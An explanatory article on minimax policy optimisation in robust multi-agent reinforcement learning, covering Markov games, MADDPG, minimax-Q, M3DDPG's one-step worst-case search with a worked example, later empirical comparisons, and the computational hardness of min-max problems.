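# Minimax policy optimisation in robust multi-agent reinforcement learning, and why it tends to produce overly conservative policies

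## Markov games and planning for the worst case

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total future reward, or return. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at once, and each is part of the others' environment. The resulting policies often fail when a partner, an opponent or the physics of the setting differs from what the agents encountered in training. Robust multi-agent reinforcement learning aims to prevent this. One of its main methods is minimax optimisation, in which each agent maximises its return on the assumption that the others, or the environment, will do the most harmful thing they are allowed to do. This protects the agent in bad conditions but tends to lower its return in normal ones, and much of the research on the method is about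 reducing that loss.

### The model

For example, *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) uses a chase in which several slow predators hunt one faster prey among large obstacles. Each time a predator collides with the prey, the predators gain reward and the prey loses some.

A Markov game is the formal model of such a setting. It has a set of states $\mathcal S$ (where the agents are and how fast they are moving), a set of actions $\mathcal A_i$ for each of the $N$ agents (which way to push), and a transition function $\mathcal T$, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and all the agents' actions. Each agent also has a reward function $r_i(s,a_1,\dots,a_N)$. Agents may not see the whole state. Agent $i$ receives an observation $o_i$, here the relative positions and velocities of the other agents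 and the positions of the obstacles. Its policy $\pi_i$ maps this observation to a probability for each action, or to a single action if the policy is deterministic, in which case it is usually written $\mu_i$.

Each agent tries to maximise its expected return,

$$R_i=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t r_i^t ,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Lowe and colleagues set it to 0.95, so a catch twenty steps away is worth about 36% of a catch now. Littman, in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (1994), the paper that brought the model into machine learning, offers another reading of $\gamma$: the probability that the game goes on after the current move.

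The last piece is the action-value function, or Q-function. $Q_i^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the return that agent $i$ can expect if the agents take the joint action $a=(a_1,\dots,a_N)$ in state $s$ and follow their policies $\pi$ from then on. It satisfies a recursion:

$$Q_i^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb E_{s'}\Big[r_i(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{a'\sim\pi}\big[Q_i^{\pi}(s',a')\big]\Big].$$

Most algorithms in this field learn from this equation. They take the reward and the next state $s'$ from one step of experience, and use the current estimate of $Q$ to estimate the return from $s'$ onward.

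### Training together

If each predator runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm, it treats the other agents as part of the environment, even though they are learning too. The same push in the same state can have different results early and late in training because the prey's policy has changed, so stored experience becomes outdated. The learning signal is also very noisy. Lowe and colleagues describe a toy game in which every agent picks one of two actions and the group earns a reward only when all choices agree. While the agents still choose at random, nearly every sample earns nothing, and the chance that a single sample moves the learner in the right direction shrinks in proportion to $0.5^N$, where $N$ is the number of agents.

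Their remedy is MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), which gives each agent two neural networks. The actor is the agent's policy and uses only its own observation. The centralised critic estimates $Q_i$ from the actions of all agents and state information $\mathbf x$, such as everyone's observations. Given all the actions, the probability of the next state does not depend on the policies that produced them, so the critic's environment stays the same as those policies change. The critic is used only in training, and each agent needs only its actor afterwards.

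The actor follows the gradient

$$\nabla_{\theta_i}J(\mu_i)=\mathbb E_{\mathbf x,a\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\nabla_{\theta_i}\mu_i(o_i)\;\nabla_{a_i}Q_i^{\mu}(\mathbf x,a)\big|_{a_i=\mu_i(o_i)}\Big],$$

where $\theta_i$ are the actor's parameters and $\mathcal D$ is a buffer of past steps. The second factor is the direction in which a small change to the agent's own action would raise its estimated value. The first factor converts that direction into a change of parameters. The other agents' actions come from the buffer.

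The critic minimises the squared difference between its estimate and a target $y$:

$$\mathcal L_i=\mathbb E\big[(Q_i^{\mu}(\mathbf x,a_1,\dots,a_N)-y)^2\big],\qquad y=r_i+\gamma\,Q_i^{\mu'}(\mathbf x',a_1',\dots,a_N')\big|_{a_j'=\mu_j'(o_j')} .$$

Primes on $\mu$ and $Q$ mark slowly updated copies of the networks. Each update moves the copies one per cent of the way towards the current networks, which keeps the target from changing abruptly. The gradient uses the other agents' recorded actions, and the target uses their predicted actions. Minimax versions of MADDPG replace these actions with harmful ones.

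MADDPG outperformed the single-agent method DDPG in a predator-prey task. MADDPG predators collided with DDPG prey 16.1 times per episode, while DDPG predators collided with MADDPG prey 10.3 times. But a better critic doesn't stop agents from overfitting to the other agents' policies in training, because $Q_i^{\pi}$ is the value of an action *given* those policies. If the prey in training always breaks left around an obstacle, the predators learn to wait on the left and do badly against prey that breaks right.

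Lanctot and colleagues (2017) measured the effect in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. They ran the same training several times, then paired agents from different runs and compared their returns with those of agents that had learned together. On a small laser-tag map with almost full observability, agents lost an average of 34.2% of their reward when paired with a partner from another run. There was no loss in two other games, gathering and pathfinding, presumably because they do not require coordination. The agents in this test learned independently, so the figure does not measure MADDPG's performance, but Lowe and colleagues report the same brittleness as a recurring problem in competitive settings.

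One response is to train agents against more varied policies. Lowe and colleagues gave each agent a small collection of policies and drew one at random for every episode; the resulting agents beat single-policy opponents by a large margin. Lanctot and colleagues trained each new policy as a best response to a mixture of earlier ones, which cut the expected loss on the laser-tag map to 5.5%. Their approach, policy-space response oracles, requires many simulations because each agent's best response needs its own. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) proposes collecting experience once and reusing it for all agents. These methods optimise average performance over a population of partners, which does not guarantee good performance with any particular partner, especially one missing from the population.

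### The max-min value

Minimax training puts a minimum where those methods have an average. Agent $i$ looks for the policy that attains

$$\max_{\pi_i}\;\min_{\pi_{-i}}\;\mathbb E[R_i],$$

where $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of everyone else. The result is the max-min value, the most that the agent can guarantee itself whatever the others do. The name "minimax" is a leftover from problems stated in losses, as Li, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, concede in a footnote before keeping it.

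Littman adopted the minimax criterion because the usual definition of an optimal policy doesn't carry over to games. With a single agent, some policy is at least as good as every other from every state, but with an opponent, the best policy usually depends on who the opponent is. The game-theoretic solution is to evaluate each policy against the opponent it does worst against. Littman noted that this measure "prefers conservative strategies" that force a draw over daring ones that win heavily against some opponents and lose heavily to others. The caution of minimax policies therefore comes partly from the criterion itself, not only from defects in later algorithms.

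The order of maximising and minimising matters. In rock-paper-scissors, scored 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, a player who must commit to one gesture before the opponent chooses will lose, so the max-min value is −1. If the opponent must commit first, the player wins, so the min-max value is 1. If both players can randomise, both values are 0, because each player can guarantee an expected score of 0 by playing each gesture with probability one third. Von Neumann's minimax theorem says that the two values are equal in every two-player game with finitely many actions where one player's gain is the other's loss (a zero-sum game) and both may randomise. In 1953, Shapley extended the idea to games with changing states, defining the model and proving that it has an equilibrium in policies that do not change over time (Solan and Vieille, 2015, *Stochastic games*).

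Those conditions are easily violated. MADDPG's actors are deterministic, so the theorem does not cover them. The chase also violates the conditions because it has more than two agents and the predators share a reward. A predator that plans against the worst behaviour of all other agents treats its teammates as allies of the prey.

Game theory's other standard solution is the Nash equilibrium: a set of policies, one per agent, such that no agent can raise its own return by changing its policy alone. In two-player zero-sum games the two notions agree. A pair of max-min policies is an equilibrium, and all such pairs have the same value. Elsewhere the agreement ends, and equilibria themselves become a weaker guide. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, point out that a game may have many equilibria with different returns, and that an equilibrium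 can be bad for everybody in it. Their example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two agents who both defect get −3 each and two who both cooperate get −1 each. Cooperating against a defector yields −5, so a max-min player defects. Two max-min players therefore end up at −3, each fully protected against a betrayal that need not have come. (Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, so worst-case planning is not solely to blame.)

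### Minimax-Q

Littman's 1994 algorithm, minimax-Q, was the first to bring this criterion into multi-agent learning. It handles two players with opposite rewards. The agent keeps a table $Q(s,a,o)$ with an entry for every state, own action $a$ and opponent's action $o$, and it defines the value of a state as

$$V(s)=\max_{\pi}\;\min_{o}\;\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(s,a,o),$$

with $\pi$ ranging over all probability distributions on its actions. After each move that earns reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, the agent shifts $Q(s,a,o)$ a little towards $r+\gamma V(s')$, then solves a small linear program to find the new best distribution for $s$. Ordinary Q-learning has the same structure, with a plain maximum in place of the max-min and no record of the opponent's action.

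Littman tested minimax-Q on a two-player soccer game on a 4-by-5 grid. A player who moves into the other's square loses the ball, so a good defender can block any predictable attacker forever. He trained four policies for a million steps each, froze them, and let each play 100,000 steps against a random player and against a hand-written one. He then trained a new challenger to beat each policy.

| Learning rule | Opponent in training | Won against random player (games completed) | Won against hand-written player | Won against own challenger |
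|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q | random player | 99.3% (6,500) | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q | another minimax-Q learner | 99.3% (7,200) | 53.7% | 37.5% |
| Q-learning | random player | 99.4% (11,300) | 26.1% | 0.0% |
| Q-learning | another Q-learner | 99.5% (8,600) | 76.3% | 0.0% |

The last column supports the worst-case criterion. The Q-learners never scored against an opponent trained to beat them, while the minimax policies won over a third of their games. In theory the minimax policies should have broken even, and Littman attributes the shortfall to incomplete training. However, Q-learning produces deterministic policies, and every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence, so much of minimax-Q's advantage came from randomising rather than from pessimism.

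Two of the policies trained against the same random player. The Q-learner finished 11,300 games and the minimax learner only 6,500, with practically the same share of wins. The minimax policy chose its moves for an ideal opponent, so it took longer to score against a weak one. In the terms of later work, it had better worst-case performance (return under the most harmful opponent allowed) and lower nominal performance (return when others behave as expected).

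In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman recalls that he could not prove in 1994 that minimax-Q converges, and that a proof followed in later work with Csaba Szepesvári. He doubts that a meaningful solution exists for games whose rewards are not opposite. He also reports a criticism that the experiment should not have frozen the agent's policy, because an agent that goes on learning could correct whatever an opponent exploits. The 1994 paper had already argued that an opponent may deliberately teach such an agent bad habits and then punish them. Littman now thinks that both kinds of test are useful.

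### Disturbances as an opponent

An agent can also plan for the worst when nobody else is there. Morimoto and Doya, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, a conference paper of 2000 that later authors mostly cite in its 2005 journal version, started from a practical complaint: a controller that learns in simulation fails when the simulator is wrong. They borrowed the answer from a branch of engineering called H-infinity control, which treats modelling error as an outside force on the system and assumes that the force is as damaging as possible. A second learner, the disturber, produces that force $w$ while the actor produces the control $u$. The actor's reward becomes

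$$q=r(x,u)+\eta^2\,w^{\top}w .$$

The second term rewards the actor for withstanding a disturbance. The disturber minimises what the actor maximises, so the same term penalises it for every disturbance, and it acts only where the damage exceeds the penalty. A larger $\eta$ therefore leads to weaker disturbances. If $\eta$ is too small, the problem has no solution.

They tested the controllers on swinging up a pendulum and holding it upright. Both the robust controller and a standard one learned the task with a weight of 1 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.01. When the weight was raised to 3 kg and the friction to 0.3, the robust controller still succeeded but the standard one failed. On the original pendulum, the standard controller needed fewer swings. This is one task with one altered pendulum, but the trade-off is the same as in Littman's soccer. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*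 (Pinto et al., 2017) later applied the idea to deep neural networks, again treating differences between training and test conditions as extra forces on the system.

### What an adversary may control

Every minimax method needs a definition of what the adversary may do. The adversary's options form the uncertainty set, and the set's radius is its size, measured as distance from the expected case. With a radius of zero, the method reduces to ordinary training. Methods differ first in what the adversary controls and then in the radius.

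The adversary may control the other agents' actions. In a predator-prey game, for example, the prey dodges in whichever direction most reduces the learning predator's reward, or a fellow predator gets in the way. Littman studied this setting, and Li and colleagues extend it to MADDPG.

The adversary may instead control the environment's dynamics, as Morimoto and Doya's disturber does. The agents all behave as expected, but the ground might be slippery or a body heavier than in the simulator. In robust Markov games, which generalise this to many agents, the adversary picks the transition function from a set around the expected one.

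The adversary may instead control what the agents observe, falsifying $o_i$ while leaving the environment and the agents themselves unchanged. An error of one body's width in the prey's apparent position can send a predator round the wrong side of an obstacle.

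## Minimax MADDPG and its one-step search for the worst case

Littman could find the opponent's worst action by comparing the entries of a table. A predator cannot do this when its prey can push in any direction with any force and its critic is a neural network. Li and colleagues adapted the minimax criterion to this setting in 2019. Their algorithm, minimax multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient (M3DDPG), keeps MADDPG's actors and centralised critics but changes which actions of the other agents go into the critic.

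### The objective and its Q-function

Each agent $i$ maximises

$$J_M(\theta_i)=\min_{a_{-i}^0,\,a_{-i}^1,\dots}\;\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\,r_i(s^t,a_i^t,a_{-i}^t)\Big],\qquad a_i^t=\mu_i(o_i^t),$$

where $a_{-i}^t$ stands for everyone else's actions at time $t$. The agent's own actions come from its policy, and the others' actions come from the minimisation. Each state depends on all the harmful actions before it, so the worst sequence may do little damage for five steps in order to trap a predator behind an obstacle on the sixth.

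Searching over whole sequences is hopeless, so Li and colleagues define a modified Q-function that works one step at a time:

$$Q_{M,i}(s,a_1,\dots,a_N)=r_i(s,a_1,\dots,a_N)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}\Big[\min_{a'_{-i}}\,Q_{M,i}(s',a'_i,a'_{-i})\Big|_{a'_i=\mu_i(o'_i)}\Big].$$

This is the ordinary recursion for $Q$, except that it takes a minimum over the other agents' next actions instead of using their expected behaviour. The minimum applies from the next state onward, so the current actions $a_1,\dots,a_N$ can be anything, including what the agents actually did.

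Minimax-Q let the agent choose a probability distribution before the opponent replied. In Minimax MADDPG, the agent's next action is already fixed at $\mu_i(o'_i)$ when the minimum is taken, so the agent is like a rock-paper-scissors player who has to show a gesture first. The adversary also sets all the other agents' actions jointly, using the full state, whereas real opponents each choose their own action and see only their own observation.

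### What changes in the actor and the critic

MADDPG's actor update feeds the other agents' recorded actions into the critic. M3DDPG feeds in the worst ones:

$$\nabla_{\theta_i}J_M=\mathbb E_{\mathbf x\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\nabla_{\theta_i}\mu_i(o_i)\;\nabla_{a_i}Q_{M,i}(\mathbf x,a_i,a^{\star}_{-i})\big|_{a_i=\mu_i(o_i)}\Big],\qquad a^{\star}_{-i}=\arg\min_{a_{-i}}Q_{M,i}(\mathbf x,a_i,a_{-i}).$$

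The critic's target changes in the same way, with primes again marking the slowly updated copies of the networks:

$$y=r_i+\gamma\,Q'_{M,i}(\mathbf x',a'_i,a'^{\star}_{-i}),\qquad a'^{\star}_{-i}=\arg\min_{a'_{-i}}Q'_{M,i}(\mathbf x',a'_i,a'_{-i}).$$

The usual policy gradient formula still holds where the worst reply is unique. The worst reply depends on the agent's parameters $\theta_i$ because it shifts when $a_i$ shifts, but this shift has no first-order effect on the value. Li and colleagues instead justify the formula by arguing that the worst reply does not depend on $\theta_i$, which is not strictly true.

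The algorithm needs the minimum in both the actor update and the critic's target. With a minimum only in the actor update, the agent would prepare for one harmful action followed by normal behaviour for the rest of the game. The minimum in the critic's target extends the worst case to every later step.

During training, all the agents act on their own policies with some exploration noise, and the buffer records what happened. The harmful actions are never carried out and exist only as inputs to the critic. If the prey always breaks left, for example, the predator's update uses the critic's prediction for a prey that breaks somewhat less to the left, and this prediction may be poor if the buffer contains few such moves. Guo, Liu and Zhou (2025) argue in *SAJA*, a paper on attacking multi-agent policies, that an attack that follows only the critic is unreliable because an imperfectly trained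 critic has poor gradients. Their attacks that combined the critic's value with the distance from the original action lowered the reward further than critic-only attacks in 14 of 15 settings, though by small margins.

### One gradient step in place of the inner problem

The two minimisations are the hard part because actions are continuous and the critic is a non-linear network, so no formula gives the worst action. The algorithm would have to search for it for every sample in every batch, for each agent, in both updates. Li and colleagues judged that running a full gradient descent each time would take too much computation, so they borrowed a shortcut from adversarial training, a supervised learning technique that trains a classifier on inputs altered to raise its error.

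For a small change $\varepsilon_j$ in another agent's action, the critic is approximately linear:

$$Q_{M,i}(\dots,a_j+\varepsilon_j,\dots)\approx Q_{M,i}(\dots,a_j,\dots)+\varepsilon_j\cdot\nabla_{a_j}Q_{M,i}.$$

A linear function falls fastest in the direction opposite to its gradient. The one-step approximation therefore replaces the search with

$$\hat\varepsilon_j=-\alpha_j\,\nabla_{a_j}Q_{M,i}(\mathbf x,a_1,\dots,a_N),\qquad a^{\star}_j=a_j+\hat\varepsilon_j\quad\text{for every } j\neq i.$$

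Here $a_j$ is the action that MADDPG would use in the same update. One extra gradient computation gives the perturbations for all the other agents.

That extra computation still slows training. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023), which proposes a rival method, includes timings on a single graphics card. On a small StarCraft II battle, M3DDPG took 0.41 seconds per training epoch and MADDPG took 0.28. On a task in which ten robots gather at one spot, M3DDPG took 2.16 seconds and MADDPG took 0.61.

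The coefficient $\alpha$ controls how far the other agents' actions move. At $\alpha=0$ the algorithm is MADDPG. If $\alpha$ is small, the linear approximation is accurate, but the agent trains only against slight disturbances and its policy may be far from the minimax solution. If $\alpha$ is large, the approximation is poor and the agent may fail to learn.

The approximation also changes the problem being solved, because it limits the other agents to actions close to the ones they would have taken anyway, while the original objective allows them any action. In effect, the method has a small uncertainty set around the others' current behaviour, and $\alpha$ controls both the radius of that set and the search inside it.

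### A worked example

Take one other agent, whose action $b$ lies between −1 and 1, and hold the agent's own action fixed. Let the critic be

$$Q(b)=4b^4-4b^2+b+1 .$$

The other agent plays $b=0.3$, where $Q$ is about 0.97. The curve has a shallow valley near $b=0.63$, a deep one near $b=-0.76$, and a ridge between them near $b=0.13$. Its gradient is $Q'(b)=16b^3-8b+1$, which is −0.968 at the current action. A step with $\alpha=0.1$ therefore increases $b$ by 0.0968.

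| Search for the worst action | Action found | Value of $Q$ |
|---|---|---|
| None (current action) | 0.30 | 0.97 |
| One step, $\alpha=0.1$ | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| Repeated steps until convergence | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| True minimum | −0.76 | −0.74 |
| One step, $\alpha=1.5$, clipped to the allowed range | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The single small step achieves about 6% of the possible damage. Repeating it achieves about 18%, because descent from 0.3 stops in the shallow valley and the deep one lies across the ridge. If the other agent had been playing 0.1, repeated steps would have led down the other side of the ridge to the true minimum. The severity of the worst case in training therefore depends on what the other agent is doing at the time.

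One step works well if the other agent can deviate only a little. Among actions within 0.1 of the current one, the lowest value is 0.862, at $b=0.4$, and the step reaches 0.866. If the agent can deviate by more than about 0.49, the worst allowed action lies beyond the ridge, and descent from $b=0.3$ will not reach it, however many steps it takes.

The last row shows the opposite failure. A step with $\alpha=1.5$ moves $b$ far past the shallow valley, to 1.75. Clipping brings it back to 1, where $Q$ is twice its starting value, so the supposed worst case is better for the agent than normal behaviour.

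Steps that go the wrong way also occur in supervised learning. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) finds that when classifiers are trained with single-step attacks, some of the altered inputs lower the classifier's loss instead of raising it. A few of these inputs appear before a collapse known as catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (2026) reports that within a few epochs, robustness against multi-step attacks drops to 0% while robustness against the single-step attack rises rapidly. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) points out that the collapse is easy to miss because accuracy on unaltered inputs stays high. Remedies include starting the step from a random point and adapting its size to each input. Multi-step attacks remain the standard for training robust classifiers when computation is not the main concern.

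M3DDPG may be less prone to this collapse. Training can reshape a classifier's loss surface until single steps become misleading, whereas M3DDPG's critic is trained to fit observed rewards and the actor cannot alter it directly. But the supervised results show that a model can withstand a one-step adversary and still have no robustness against a better search.

### Why a fixed step size was unstable

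The length of a plain gradient step depends on the size of the gradient, which can change for reasons unrelated to danger. Suppose every reward in the example is multiplied by ten. The best policies stay the same, but the gradient becomes ten times larger. A step with $\alpha=0.1$ now overshoots to $b=1$, and $Q$ rises from 9.7 to 20.

Li and colleagues found that a fixed $\alpha$ could make learning very unstable, which they attribute to the changing scale of the gradients during training. Their first remedy keeps only the gradient's direction:

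$$\hat\varepsilon_j=-\alpha_j\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert},\qquad g=\nabla_{a_j}Q_{M,i}(\mathbf x,a_1,\dots,a_N).$$

Every perturbation now has length $\alpha_j$, so $\alpha_j$ is the radius of the uncertainty set for agent $j$. In the example, this step moves the action to exactly 0.4, the worst action within 0.1, whatever the units of reward.

In some harder environments training was still unstable. Li and colleagues suspect that the cause was the size of the actions, which can vary drastically within one episode. A perturbation of 0.1 matters little to an action of length 1 and overwhelms one of length 0.05. Their alternative makes the perturbation proportional to the action:

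$$\hat\varepsilon_j=-\alpha_j\,\lVert a_j\rVert\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}.$$

With $\alpha=0.1$ this moves $b$ only from 0.30 to 0.33 and lowers $Q$ to 0.94. An odd side effect is that if another agent's current action is zero, its perturbation is zero too, however much harm that agent could do by moving.

Normalising doesn't remove the need to tune the step size, and the values tried in two papers span four orders of magnitude. Li and colleagues chose $\alpha$ from 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Bukharin and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, implemented M3DDPG themselves for comparison and tuned the step size in each setting between 0.00001 and 0.01.

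Each agent has its own $\alpha_j$, so the method can treat opponents and teammates differently. Li and colleagues write that ideally only competitors would need perturbing, but that smaller perturbations of teammates improved the policies further, though they give no figures for this. One plausible reason is that a teammate with a small perturbation acts as a slightly inaccurate partner, and training with such partners discourages an agent from relying on their exact movements. The unrestricted minimum in the objective would instead have the same teammate choose the actions that are worst for the agent.

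### The original tests

Li and colleagues tested M3DDPG on four of Lowe and colleagues' particle-world tasks, each with a team of "normal" agents and a single opponent:

- **Covert communication:** a speaker sends a message to a listener, encrypted with a key that the two share, while the opponent tries to read it.
- **Keep-away:** two agents try to reach a landmark and push the opponent away from it.
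- **Physical deception:** two agents know which of two landmarks is the target and the opponent does not, so they spread out over both to hide the answer.
- **Predator-prey:** the chase described earlier, with three predators as the normal agents.

All policies were evaluated on the same 2,500 configurations of landmarks and starting positions. In the first comparison, M3DDPG and MADDPG policies played each other in both roles. On every task, the normal agents scored highest when M3DDPG agents faced a MADDPG opponent and lowest when MADDPG agents faced an M3DDPG opponent. M3DDPG therefore had the advantage in both roles. However, the paper does not report how many training runs each score is based on, and playing against a MADDPG opponent tests a policy against a different opponent, not the worst one.

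The second test comes closer to the worst case. Li and colleagues froze the trained normal agents, set the opponent's reward to the negative of theirs, and trained a new opponent from scratch with the single-agent method DDPG. They had to change the reward because the original tasks are not zero-sum. In physical deception, for instance, the opponent is normally rewarded for reaching the landmark, not for disrupting the other agents. M3DDPG agents earned a higher reward than MADDPG agents against these new opponents on all four tasks.

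The damage the new adversary could do varied with the task. In covert communication it lacks the key, so it can do little. In physical deception it can learn to infer the target from the frozen agents' first movements. Because the adversary's own training is imperfect, the agents' reward against it may still be higher than their true worst-case reward.

The test also replaces only the opponent, so the normal agents keep the teammates they trained with. All four tasks are at least partly competitive. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that, with a single gradient step, an agent meets only locally worst situations in training and may do badly against opponents with drastically different strategies.

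### An upper bound on the worst case

Sun, Kim and How (2021), in *ROMAX*, turn this limitation into a sharper objection. Let $\mathcal B$ be the set of actions that the others may take. The quantity the agent should maximise is

$$m(a_i)=\min_{a_{-i}\in\mathcal B}Q(\mathbf x,a_i,a_{-i}).$$

The one-step method evaluates $Q$ at a single member of $\mathcal B$. The minimum over $\mathcal B$ cannot exceed the value at any one member, so the result $\hat m(a_i)$ is an upper bound on the worst case $m(a_i)$. The agent maximises this bound, which can raise $\hat m$ while $m$ stays the same or falls. A lower bound would be more useful because the true minimum could never be worse than the bound, and ROMAX is built on that idea.

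Suppose the agent in the worked example has a second action, which is worth 0.5 whatever the other agent does. The one-step method estimates the original action's worst case as 0.87, so it picks that action. Repeated descent would make the same choice, with an estimate of 0.67. But the original action's true worst case is −0.74, so a true max-min agent would pick the second action.

The error also passes from one step of the game to the next through the critic's target. Write $\hat Q_i$ for the value that the one-step recursion converges to when the agents' policies are held fixed and the critic fits perfectly. Then

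$$Q_{M,i}\;\leq\;\hat Q_i\;\leq\;Q_i^{\mu},$$

where $Q_i^{\mu}$ is MADDPG's value, for which the others behave as expected. The left inequality holds because each target uses a value at least as high as the true minimum. The right one holds as long as the gradient step never overshoots and raises the value. If the search misses the minimum by at most $\delta$ at each step, $\hat Q_i$ can exceed $Q_{M,i}$ by as much as $\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.95$, that is $19\delta$.

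An incomplete search is therefore an optimistic error. It moves M3DDPG away from the minimax solution and towards MADDPG, which explains why the resulting policies can be weak against a determined adversary. It does not by itself explain why they can be too cautious. A perfect search would make the estimated worst case lower still, so the causes of caution have to lie elsewhere, starting with the criterion and the choice of uncertainty set. (Errors in the critic are a separate matter and can go either way. Minimising a noisy estimate tends to pick out actions whose value the critic happens to underestimate, which adds some pessimism.)

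### Later comparisons

Later results for M3DDPG are less favourable than the original ones. Most come from researchers presenting a competing method, who have less reason to tune M3DDPG carefully than their own method.

Sun and colleagues trained each algorithm with five random seeds and played the resulting policies against one another. In predator-prey, M3DDPG did better than MADDPG in both roles. Its predators earned a total of 0.51 per step over three kinds of opponent, against 0.17 for MADDPG's, and its prey lost 2.05 against 2.36. In physical deception, M3DDPG's combined score for both roles was slightly worse, at −1.55 against −1.46, but the gap is smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. When Sun and colleagues fixed the prey's policies and trained new predators to exploit them, M3DDPG and MADDPG prey did about equally well. They suggest this is because M3DDPG is sensitive to its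 step size. They describe M3DDPG with the plain gradient step, so part of this sensitivity may be what Li and colleagues' normalised steps were meant to remove.

Guo and colleagues attacked trained predators with 20 gradient steps on both their observations and their actions. When all three predators were under attack, M3DDPG, which they had adapted to a critic shared by all agents, lost 6.55% of its reward, and MADDPG lost 5.44%. They take such results as a sign that better-trained models can be more vulnerable, because their gradients guide the attacker better. The evidence for this is thin. M3DDPG started from a slightly higher reward (136.3 against 134.6), the two were nearly equal under attack (127.4 and 127.3), and these differences are small compared with the standard deviations of around 70.

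Their figures for attacks on actions alone are more relevant, since M3DDPG was not designed to protect against false observations. M3DDPG lost about 2.5% of its reward with one predator under attack and 2.3% with two, while MADDPG lost 3.4% and 4.3%. With all three under attack, M3DDPG lost more than MADDPG, 5.0% against 3.6%. Given the spread of the scores, there is no clear difference between the two methods.

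The *Mutual Information Regularization* paper used a harder test, in which a newly trained adversary takes over one member of a cooperative team. M3DDPG and the other robust methods tested withstood the disturbances they had met in training, but the new adversaries easily defeated them. We would expect this result from a search that finds only weak adversaries. M3DDPG still helped in a trial with ten small physical robots. With MADDPG, several robots malfunctioned and the group failed to gather. M3DDPG did substantially better, although the adversary still led one or more robots astray.

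The optimistic error does not explain one early result. Wang and Wu (2019), in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Policies*, used Li and colleagues' own code in cooperative navigation, where a team has to cover a set of landmarks without colliding and has no opponent. M3DDPG scored lowest of the three methods tested, below plain MADDPG. Wang and Wu blame its assumption that all the other agents are adversaries, which they call unrealistic in a fully cooperative task. Their version of M3DDPG was also more pessimistic than the original, because it had to prepare for the worst of three wind conditions, while MADDPG trained on the average of the three. With either source of pessimism, the loss came from preparing for harm that did not occur, and a more accurate search for the worst case would not have prevented it.

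## More accurate ways to find the worst case

M3DDPG's single gradient step finds actions slightly worse for the agent than normal behaviour, but can miss much worse ones further away. Later methods repeat the step, compute a lower bound on the true worst case, or train the adversary as a separate learner. All of these methods still approximate the worst case.

### Why the nested problem is hard

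Even by itself, the inner problem of finding the worst action is hard. The critic is a neural network, and Sun and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that finding the exact range of such a network's output is NP-complete. A fast algorithm that always finds the worst action therefore probably doesn't exist.

When the agent and the adversary both adjust, even a modest, local kind of solution is hard to find. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, study a smooth function $f(x,y)$ that one player lowers by choosing $x$ and the other raises by choosing $y$. Here $x$ is the adversary's choice and $y$ the agent's. A point $(x^\star,y^\star)$ is a local min-max solution if neither player can gain $\varepsilon$ or more by moving a distance of at most $\delta$:

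$$f(x^\star,y^\star)<f(x,y^\star)+\varepsilon,\qquad f(x^\star,y^\star)>f(x^\star,y)-\varepsilon .$$

If $\delta$ covers the players' whole range, there may be no such point. Take $f=(x-y)^2$ with both numbers between 0 and 1, where the adversary wants to match the agent's number and the agent wants to avoid a match. The agent gets 0 if it commits first, but if the adversary commits first, its best choice is ½, which lets the agent get ¼. Whatever pair they choose, at least one player would do better by switching. Deciding whether a given function has even an approximate solution of this kind is NP-hard.

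If $\delta$ is small enough relative to $\varepsilon$, a solution always exists, but finding one is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but have no known fast algorithm. The best-known example is computing a Nash equilibrium of a general game. Daskalakis and colleagues also show that, in the worst case, the number of queries (requests for the value and gradient of $f$ at a chosen point) grows exponentially with the number of variables. The second player makes the problem much harder, since finding a local minimum of a single function takes a number of queries proportional only to $1/\varepsilon$, even if the function has many valleys.

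Sun and colleagues cite this result as their reason for approximating, but in 2020 it did not quite apply to them. The proof needs constraints under which one player's choice limits what the other may do, whereas in minimax training each side has its own set of allowed actions. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that the problem stays PPAD-hard with separate constraints. A few months later, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, extended the exponential query bound, which does not depend on any assumption about PPAD, to this case.

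*CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, 2026) shows that even when each player chooses a single number, any deterministic algorithm needs at least on the order of $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ queries in the worst case to reach an error of $\varepsilon$. Reducing the error a hundredfold therefore raises this minimum tenfold.

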